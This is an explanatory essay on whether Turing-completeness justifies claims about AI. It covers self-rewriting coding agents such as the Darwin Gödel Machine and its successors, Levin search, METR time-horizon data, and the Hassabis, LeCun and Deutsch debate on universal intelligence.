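A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary software, often called a scaffold, that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. The scaffold is itself a program, so the agent can rewrite part of itself. Some people who build such agents justify the design by arguing that because the programming language is Turing-complete, the agent could in principle turn into anything.

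### "Darwin Complete" environments

The argument first appeared in a proposal about environments, Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019). Clune suggested that researchers could build an algorithm that produces general AI, as biological evolution produced the human mind, instead of designing it by hand. Such an algorithm would need a steady supply of new environments for its agents to learn in. Clune and others had already written POET, a program that invented obstacle courses for simulated robots, but it could vary only the hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it could never produce a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess. Clune wanted an encoding that could describe any possible learning environment, and called this "Darwin Complete", by analogy with "Turing Complete".

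Clune's candidate for a Darwin Complete encoding was a neural network that generates environments. Because recurrent networks are Turing-complete, it could in theory generate anything from a set of labelled pictures to a virtual world with sound and smell. In experiments so far, it had generated images to teach a second network to recognise handwritten digits. People would not recognise the images, but the second network learned from them four times faster than from real digits. Clune warned that the encoding might be too expressive, making the space of environments too large to search, and suggested restricting it to worlds with realistic physics. Useful environments would then be easier to find, but the encoding would no longer be Darwin Complete.

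*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used Python code instead. A language model looks at tasks that simulated robots have learned or failed to learn, proposes a new one, and writes the code for the world and the reward. A second check discards tasks that are too similar to earlier ones, and a robot trains on the rest. Faldor and colleagues wrote that because Python is Turing-complete, the system "could potentially create any computable environment", such as one in which an agent has to build a computer in Minecraft.

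Faldor and colleagues built a system that wrote code for a single physics simulator, PyBullet. Its robot had six possible actions: moving forwards or backwards, turning left or right, jumping and doing nothing. Picking up a cup is an easy task to specify in Python, but a robot with only those six actions could never learn to do it. Each task also had its own separately trained agent, so adding more kinds of tasks did not produce one agent with more skills. Faldor and colleagues acknowledged that searching all possible environments might be intractable or even impossible, because the search could keep producing trivial, repetitive or hopelessly difficult tasks forever. To avoid this, they relied on the language model to select tasks that people would find interesting.

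### Searching for agent designs

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) applied the same reasoning to the agents themselves. They had a language model, the "meta agent", write new agents in Python, test them and store them in an archive that it consulted before writing the next one. They argued that this approach "theoretically enables the learning of any possible agentic system" because most programming languages are Turing-complete.

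Turing-completeness alone doesn't justify the word "learning." Hu and colleagues divide the method into a search space (the set of agents the code could express), a search algorithm and a way of scoring the results. Turing-completeness describes only the search space. In their experiment on ARC, a set of visual logic puzzles, the search consisted of 25 attempts by GPT-4, scored on 20 puzzles. The meta agent filled in one function in a short framework that already handled prompts and calls to the model, rather than writing whole agents, because Hu and colleagues considered starting from nothing inefficient.

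Even this small search found useful designs. The best new agents beat the best hand-designed ones by 13.6 points out of 100 on a reading test and by 14.4 percentage points on school mathematics. The best ARC agent used several kinds of feedback to improve its answers, combining ideas from the 5th, 11th and 12th attempts. The archive was valuable because it kept these ideas even though none had scored especially well when it first appeared.

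### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Hu and colleagues' meta agent never changes, even as the agents it writes improve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction in *Darwin Gödel Machine* by having each coding agent modify its own code. The name refers to computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. Zhang and colleagues note that Python's Turing-completeness gives the system "the potential to build any computable machine".

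The system starts with one agent in its archive and repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. The agent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The agent adds the feature to its own code, producing a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
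5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent can change its prompts, its tools and the order of its steps, but not the language model, the tests, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues would like future versions to retrain the model too, but considered this too expensive and complicated for their first experiments.

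The original agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems to fix in real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages. The agents had learned to edit individual lines, make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best attempt. In a comparison where the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon tapered off. Without the archive, one bad modification made later improvements harder.

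Turing-completeness can't explain the agent's improvement from solving 20% of the tasks to solving 50%, because the original agent could already run Python, which is Turing-complete.

How much the evolved code helped depended heavily on the frozen model it used. Zhang and colleagues ran the code on SWE-bench with two other models. With o3-mini, it solved 33.0% of the tasks, up from 23.0% for the original code. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5%, up from 19.0%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities limit their system.

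The improvements also carried over to other tasks, though unevenly. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The one evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, only slightly more than the original agent's 20.0%.

### Stronger successors in 2026

Later systems kept the language model frozen and made better use of each test. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favours agents whose descendants do well, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also changed what an agent sees before it edits itself. Earlier systems usually showed the agent one failed attempt. This one can also show it its attempts at two different tasks, to reveal a recurring weakness, or another agent's attempt at the same task.

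Using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised its score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% from the same start with the same number of tests. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the Mendel Gödel Machine rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine rose to 73.3%. These runs used a much newer model than the original Darwin Gödel Machine and started from far higher scores, so the final scores don't measure how much the method itself has improved.

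The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 93% on that benchmark, which leaves little room for further gains. It was still weak on SWE-bench Pro, which involves larger and harder projects, solving 26.7% of the tasks, up from 16.7%.

In November 2026, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed the programming tests from the loop altogether. In their system, ELITE, the agent makes seven separate modifications to the same parent. The model then reads the seven resulting programs and writes a new version that combines the compatible parts. Automatic checks establish only that the new version runs properly. The researchers compared it with the two earlier systems on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and then tried the evolved agents on two other benchmarks:

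| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The Darwin and Huxley systems had used the same 60 Pro tasks to guide their evolution, and almost none of their gain carried over to the other benchmarks. Much of the gain probably came from adapting to those particular tasks. Somewhat more carried over with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. For example, the Huxley version's score on Polyglot rose from 50% to 58%.

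Ren and colleagues also followed one ELITE run through ten rounds. The first successful update raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more updates added only five points in total, and the score fell twice during the run. Progress was steadier in a run with Claude Opus 5.5 and a different starting scaffold, where the score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after one update, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six. So the gains don't always level off early, but neither run was long enough to show where they would end. The model again mattered a great deal. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE improved from 33.3% to only 45.6%.

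*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an agent that works on research problems and can edit its own prompts, tools and notes. In October 2026 it beat four published records in quantum information in a campaign that cost about $180 in model usage. One result was a circuit with six layers of operations, where the best known circuit with as many gates needed eight. The agent's changes to itself contributed little to these results. It formally tried once to adopt a playbook it had written, but the system rejected the playbook because it cost too much to run. Changes that Ganesan made by hand were decisive for several results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dependence in EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own rules of thumb but needed its user to remove the useless ones.

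### The cost of searching blindly

The Darwin Gödel Machine made its gains with 80 modifications and the Mendel version with 24. A search without any knowledge of programming would have made no progress in so few attempts, as computer scientist Leonid Levin's universal search shows.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea behind Levin's search with two methods for solving the same problem. If you don't know which is faster, you can run both, giving each half of your computer's time. You then wait at most twice as long as the faster method would have taken alone. Levin's search divides the time among all possible programs, giving a program that is *l* bits long a share of 2<sup>−*l*</sup>, so shorter programs get more. The search checks each answer a program produces and stops when one is correct. This works only for problems whose answers are quick to check.

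If some program of *l* bits solves the problem in *t* steps, the search takes roughly 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t* steps. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) attributes the method's limited practical use to the factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup>. A 100-bit program is about as long as 12 characters of ordinary text, but finding it would take about 10<sup>30</sup> steps even if the program ran in a single step. At 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second, the search would last about 40,000 years. Each extra ten bits of length makes the search about 1,000 times longer.

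Levin's search is nevertheless optimal in a technical sense. The factor 2<sup>*l*</sup> depends on the program, not on the problem's size, so as problems get larger, the search slows down no faster than the best program does. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, points out that this kind of optimality ignores constant factors. Since people solve hard problems, Levin concludes that we must have "some quite efficient and quite universal guessing algorithms built-in". A later variant of the search nearly eliminates the multiplying factor, but it must first search through proofs, which adds a fixed delay. According to *The New AI*, a fixed delay is generally preferable to a multiplying factor, but this one may also be huge.

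### How a language model shortens the search

According to *The New AI*, if a searcher gives a program a share *P* of its time, and the program needs *t* steps, the search takes at most about *t*/*P* steps. Blind search sets *P* to 2<sup>−*l*</sup> for a program of length *l*, but the share doesn't have to depend on length. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human code which programs are likely to be useful, so it can give them a much larger share.

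Suppose an agent needs a particular 50-token program. Choosing each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce it about once in 10<sup>235</sup> attempts. A model that gives each correct token a 95% probability would write it about once in 13 attempts. Usually many programs do the same job, so the odds of writing one that works are better in both cases.

Longer programs are much harder to write in one go. With the same 95% chance of getting each token right, an agent would write a correct 500-token program about once in 140 billion attempts. But if it can write the program in ten parts and test each one separately, it needs only about 130 attempts in total. An archive helps similarly by letting agents build on changes that already work. Neither approach helps when a partly correct program performs no better than a wrong one, as with the hidden parity rule or a Minecraft flying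 machine with a part missing.

A model can be good at guessing which changes will help. In the ELITE run, six of the first seven modifications raised the score from 60.0% to between 76.7% and 83.3%, though the other reduced it to 3.3%. By contrast, almost all the random mutations that Ofria and colleagues tested in redcode were harmful. The survey by Ren and colleagues makes the same comparison with earlier self-modifying systems, which had to search through low-level code or the raw weights of a neural network.

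Learned preferences can also slow the search, because a model that spends more of its time on familiar kinds of program has less for unfamiliar ones. If the model would almost never write the best program, finding it may take longer than a blind search would. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives every archived agent some chance of selection, but this doesn't help if the model never proposes the right change to any of them.

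### What self-revision can and cannot add

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) examines what agents could gain from rewriting themselves if time and memory were unlimited. A single Turing machine can simulate the whole process, including every change the agent makes to itself and to its way of making changes, so any yes-or-no problem the process can solve was already computable. An agent can't rewrite itself into one that solves the halting problem, no matter how many times it improves its method of improvement. If the agent also consults an outside source, such as a database or a person, rewriting itself still can't take it beyond what is computable with that source's help.

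Lu stresses that this does not limit how much an agent can improve in practice. For example, an agent could keep adding answers to a stored table and so answer more and more questions quickly, without ever solving a previously uncomputable problem.

An agent may also need outside help with a problem that is easy to compute. In Lu's example, a teacher has a hidden rule that uses a fixed subset of the last three binary digits of a number. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the digits in that subset are 1s, and 0 otherwise. A very short program can carry out any of the eight possible rules, but the agent has to find out which one the teacher is using by asking for the answers to particular numbers.

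Suppose the secret rule uses the last two digits, and the agent asks about 3, 5 and 6. A different rule, which uses only the third digit from the right, gives the same three answers:

| Number | In binary | Rule using the last two digits | Rule using only the third digit from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

The agent has asked three different questions and still can't tell these rules apart. Its question about 6 was wasted, because under every rule of this kind the answers for 3 and 5 determine the answer for 6. If it had asked about 1 instead, it would have identified the rule and never needed the teacher again. It needed at least three questions, because two yes-or-no answers can distinguish only four possibilities. Rewriting itself between questions, however cleverly, can't reduce that number, because only the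 teacher has the missing information.

The agent can be sure that three well-chosen questions are enough only because it knows that the rule depends on three digits. Lu proves that no program can take an arbitrary list of possible rules, each written as code, and always produce a set of questions that distinguishes them. For example, one rule might always output 0, while another outputs 1 only for numbers larger than the number of steps some computation takes to halt. A program that could always find a question separating such a pair, or show that none exists, would solve the halting problem. In general, an agent that has passed all its tests may be unable to prove that it has learned the right rule.

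Lu also tested agents that revised their choice of questions, using rules with up to 12 digits. With 12 digits, after a change in which numbers came up most often, an agent that kept revising its questions could be certain of the answer for about 50% of the numbers it might face, averaged over the questioning. An agent that kept its old questions could be certain for about 9%. A simple fixed method did slightly better than the self-revising agent, reaching 53% while examining the sample numbers about one sixty-fifth as often.

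### Time horizons

Coding agents have improved enormously without becoming any more universal, since they could already run any program. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's original plot showed the time horizons of the leading models doubling about every four months, which is roughly an eightfold increase in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the plot in November with much longer tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

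These figures are approximate because they depend on METR's choice of tasks. In an earlier update in January, METR (2026) lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Much of the growth came from new language models, which the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors were not allowed to change. AI systems may now be speeding up the development of those models too. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

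The gains are clearest on tasks whose answers a program can check. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in programming, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents' performance drops substantially when METR assesses the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Like Levin's search, reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, needs a dependable way to recognise success. A Turing-complete language can express any computable test, but someone still has to work out what the test should be.

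## Hassabis and LeCun: brains and AI models as approximate Turing machines

Clune and the builders of self-improving agents argued from the universality of programming languages and neural networks. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis made a similar argument about human brains and foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data for many uses. He was answering Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who had said on a podcast that people are highly specialised and only think they are general, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

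Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, a term for the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis wrote that, in theory, a general architecture can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he called brains and foundation models "approximate Turing Machines". He also conceded that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from.

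LeCun granted part of this in a reply on X. He wrote that a properly trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing-complete, but that people are very inefficient at most computational problems. In February 2026 he and three co-authors published a longer answer, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing-complete. This is compatible with LeCun's post, because pens and paper provide memory that a brain alone lacks. LeCun and his co-authors add that Turing-completeness misses the point, since people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

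Both sides used chess as an example. LeCun said that people are bad at it because they can't search or remember a large tree of moves. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards. Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. LeCun was talking about how well people do a given task with limited resources, and Hassabis about how many different things people have learned to do. People can be poor at chess and still learn many different skills.

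### Counting the functions a brain could compute

In his post, LeCun also counted the possible yes-or-no functions of the signals in an optic nerve, which has roughly one million fibres. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, and the brain has to detect whether a certain pattern is present. A function that does this gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of signals. Two fibres have four combinations, and each can have either answer, so there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible functions. Three fibres have eight combinations and 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 functions. A million fibres have 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>301,030</sup>, so there are about 2<sup>10<sup>301,030</sup></sup> functions.

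The other half of the argument is the number of functions a brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons, could specify. Suppose a brain has 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and 32 bits are enough to describe each one. A full description then takes 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, so there are at most 2<sup>3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup></sup> different brains of this size, which can compute at most that many functions. This is at most one in 2<sup>10<sup>301,030</sup> − 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup></sup> of the total, and the subtraction barely changes the exponent.

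The same argument works against any finite machine. A brain with 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits could not cover every function of 52 fibres, because listing all the outputs of one such function can take 2<sup>52</sup>, or 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>, bits. A computer that stored one bit in each of the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe would reach the same limit at 266 fibres. So nothing physical is general in this sense, but the argument doesn't show that people are more specialised than an AI could be.

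The blog post *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025) objects that LeCun has widened the question, without saying so, to all possible problems in all possible universes. It defines generality as the capacity to become competent in new domains through learning and abstraction, and people clearly have that capacity.

LeCun had answered this kind of objection in an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. He argued that people can't imagine tasks beyond their comprehension, so their intelligence would seem general to them whether or not it was. His example was a container of gas. We can measure its pressure, volume and temperature, but these are a tiny part of the information needed to describe the motion of every molecule. That motion could have strong structure that we are not wired to perceive.

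That may be true of some gases, but most of the functions in LeCun's count have no structure for anyone to perceive. Almost all of them, like long records of coin tosses, have no program much shorter than the full list of their answers, and no mind could store such a list for a million fibres. A more useful question is whether there are functions with short programs that people cannot learn.

### Running a program and learning a function

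In the same interview, LeCun described a possible case in which someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a fixed random order. He was certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, but signals from neighbouring points in a scene would now arrive far apart.

Undoing the scramble is an easy computation. A table of where each fibre belongs needs a million entries of 20 bits, or about 2.5 megabytes. A program could work out much of the table from the signals. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so fibres whose signals rise and fall together were probably neighbours. If LeCun is right about the child, a person could learn to carry out this program with pen and paper and still never learn to see properly. This is only a thought experiment, but it shows how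 the ability to run a program differs from the ability to learn the function it computes.

Scrambling would make no difference to an artificial network that connects every input to every unit in its first layer, because nothing in its design specifies which inputs are neighbours. But such a network usually needs more examples to learn from ordinary pictures than one designed around neighbouring pixels. Assumptions built into a learner speed up learning when they fit the data and hinder it when they don't.

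In his concession about finite systems, Hassabis referred to the "no free lunch" theorem, which is about this trade-off. Suppose a learner has to predict a yes-or-no function of three bits and has seen the answers for seven of the eight possible inputs. Of the 256 possible functions, two fit those answers, and they give different answers for the eighth input. If all functions are equally likely, no learning method can predict the eighth answer better than a coin toss. Learning works in practice because the problems people face are not a random selection from all possible functions.

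With enough data, the learner could see all eight inputs and memorise the answers. For an arbitrary function of 50 bits, it would have to memorise about 10<sup>15</sup> answers. It can't memorise all of an endless stream of data, and Legg proved that no program can learn to predict every computable sequence.

Hassabis's claim can therefore mean two things. If it means that a single learning program can learn everything computable, it is false for predicting sequences. If it means that, for each computable task, a universal architecture could run some program that does it, the claim is true, but the system still has to learn or be given the right program.

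Hassabis did not think that AI models had solved this problem. A month after the exchange, he called current systems "nowhere near" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as having all the cognitive abilities that people have (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). The missing abilities included learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Hassabis had already called these models approximate Turing machines, so he evidently did not think that being one was enough for AGI.

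### People as universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, calls people universal explainers and uses universality to argue that no other mind could understand anything that people can't. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* on the astrophysicist Martin Rees's suggestion that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

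Deutsch's answer, which also appears in the podcast interview Patel's *David Deutsch*, has four steps:

1. Human brains are Turing-complete, so only speed and memory limit which programs they can run.
2. People can add speed and memory by using the same technology that a faster mind uses.
3. If some ability depended on special hardware, that hardware would still be a kind of computer, and people could build a replacement for it.
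4. So if people with all these aids still could not understand something, the world would not be explicable. Deutsch considers this equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

Deutsch thinks a universal computer can still fail to understand things. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he says that such a machine mainly lacks knowledge. Someone can program it to speak any language, but it can come with only a tiny part of the necessary knowledge built in. Deutsch told Patel that even an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. On this view, apes fail to understand quantum theory because they have the wrong program.

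This makes the fourth step doubtful. If a different program separates people from apes, another program might separate some other mind from people. Deutsch thinks there is no higher level to reach, because universal explainers can already explain everything explicable. But as one participant in the online discussion points out, people can't check this by looking for ideas they are unable to think of. Such ideas wouldn't have to be supernatural, because the world could be fully explicable to a mind with a different program.

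The second step also has a weakness, because people can run a program without understanding it. Another participant says that a person with endless paper and time could calculate an enormous number by following rules without understanding the result. A third accepts that people might come to understand anything if someone gradually added hardware that worked as part of their brains, but they might not be able to explain what they had learned to their earlier selves. Deutsch's argument would then be about what people could become, and an AI could still be far ahead of people today. Patel also doubted that anyone could easily expand a human brain's speed and memory.

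Patel asked whether every person could explain what the smartest people can, given that 21% to 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey. Deutsch replied that hardware could not be the cause for so many people. He said they had grown up with different ideas and interests, and could learn if they wanted to enough, just as an English speaker could learn Mandarin. Patel countered that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests a genetic difference in hardware. Deutsch suggested that some unknown feature of how adults treat children might explain the similarity.

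Patel's evidence makes it hard to believe that upbringing and interest explain all the differences. But even if Deutsch is right, people with universal brains still differ greatly in what they learn. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), another post on the blog that answered LeCun, compares Deutsch's view to saying that all Turing-complete computers are equally capable.

### When a difference in cost becomes a difference in kind

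Deutsch admits that speed matters for some problems. A person could not solve many instances of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe. But Deutsch treats this as a limitation that better hardware can fix. Aaronson argues that running time deserves more attention, because while the difference between 10 and 20 seconds may be a matter for engineers, the difference between 10 seconds and 10<sup>10<sup>10</sup></sup> seconds matters to anyone who wants to know what is possible.

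Suppose a person with pen and paper performs one step per second and a computer performs 10<sup>18</sup>. The person would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to do what the computer does in one second. By Deutsch's standard, the two have the same range.

How much this extra speed helps depends on the method. The table shows the largest problem that each could solve in 12 days, or about a million seconds:

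| Steps needed for a problem of size *n* | Person | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| *n*<sup>2</sup> | *n* = 1,000 | *n* = 1 trillion |
| 2<sup>*n*</sup> | *n* = 20 | *n* = 80 |

Complexity theorists call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, and inefficient if it grows exponentially. Aaronson acknowledges that this is a rough guide, since a method that takes 1.00000001<sup>*n*</sup> steps would be much faster in practice than one that takes *n*<sup>10,000</sup>. But the distinction has worked well, and it rarely depends on details of the machine, such as whether it has one tape or two.

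This partly supports Deutsch. Moving a method from a brain to a chip may make it vastly faster, but will not usually make an exponential method efficient. To solve the problem efficiently, an AI would need a better method, such as elimination for the hidden parity rule. It might find one that people had missed.

Quantum computers are a possible exception, since they can efficiently solve some problems for which no efficient method on an ordinary computer is known. But as Deutsch told Pinker, they can't compute any function that a Turing machine can't. Their advantage is entirely in efficiency, so there would be little reason to build one if only the range of computable functions mattered.

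### Does AI have a ceiling?

Universal machines have limits, though some people conclude from universality that AI has none. A universal machine can't solve the halting problem, and many computable problems may be out of reach too. The large class NP consists of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as Sudoku puzzles of any size. In 2011, when Aaronson was writing, nearly all complexity theorists assumed that some of these problems can't be solved efficiently. Aaronson compares a world where they all can be to one where anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

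If the theorists are right that P ≠ NP, no AI running on an ordinary computer can solve every problem in NP efficiently. If they are wrong, and the methods are fast enough in practice, machines could take over much of the work of finding proofs, as Gödel pointed out in his letter to von Neumann. Universal machines can exist in either case, so we can't infer from their existence what an AI could solve efficiently.

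An AI may also have to wait for information. Pinker, a psychologist, told Deutsch that nobody can deduce from physics alone whether a treatment works, and that clinical trials take time. Deutsch agreed, adding that an AI trying to improve its own hardware would need to do experiments, however fast it could think. The need for experiments limits the speed of progress, but doesn't show that progress must stop at any particular level.

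Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go much further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that AGI is impossible. They start with two sound objections. First, a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as you like, but the theorem that proves this doesn't show that training will find the right weights. The experiments on trained networks support this objection. Second, according to Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system, but simulating a brain this way would require knowing the starting state of about 10<sup>26</sup> particles and everything that affects the brain from outside.

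They then argue that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing in ways that past data can't represent, so a machine trained on that data can never match human intelligence. But people also learn from the past and then face new situations. If changing conditions ruled out general intelligence in machines, they would seem to rule it out in people too. A machine also doesn't have to simulate a brain to do what a brain does. Chess programs beat every human player without simulating one. And even if nothing guarantees that training will succeed, that doesn't prove it must fail.

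### Can AI surpass people?

Deutsch's version of universality leads to the opposite conclusion, that AI can't surpass people in any important way. He told Pinker that a program could never be more than an AGI, because it could not exceed the abilities of a universal Turing machine. This sets the same upper limit for people and AI, but one could still be much closer to it than the other. When Deutsch pointed out that the chip in a modern washing machine is a universal computer, Pinker replied that it would be a poor choice for playing video games.

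Goldfeder and colleagues expect AI to surpass people even though they reject the idea of general intelligence. They propose aiming for systems that can learn to outperform people at any human task and learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would judge these systems by their speed of learning. Because resources are finite, they expect specialised systems to do best, and cite AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein shapes.

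The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible functions, so it does not prove that specialists will always outperform generalists on real tasks. Real tasks often have a lot in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several related tasks together can help. LeCun's argument therefore does not rule out a single system that surpasses people at many things, though Hassabis's argument does not guarantee one.

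Deutsch could reply that people can use any computer an AI uses, and could eventually understand whatever it discovers. But many important tasks have deadlines. A chess player who worked through a program's calculations by hand would run out of time on the first move. If an AI could design a vaccine in a day and people needed ten years, the epidemic could be over before people had designed their own, even if they could later follow every step of the AI's reasoning.
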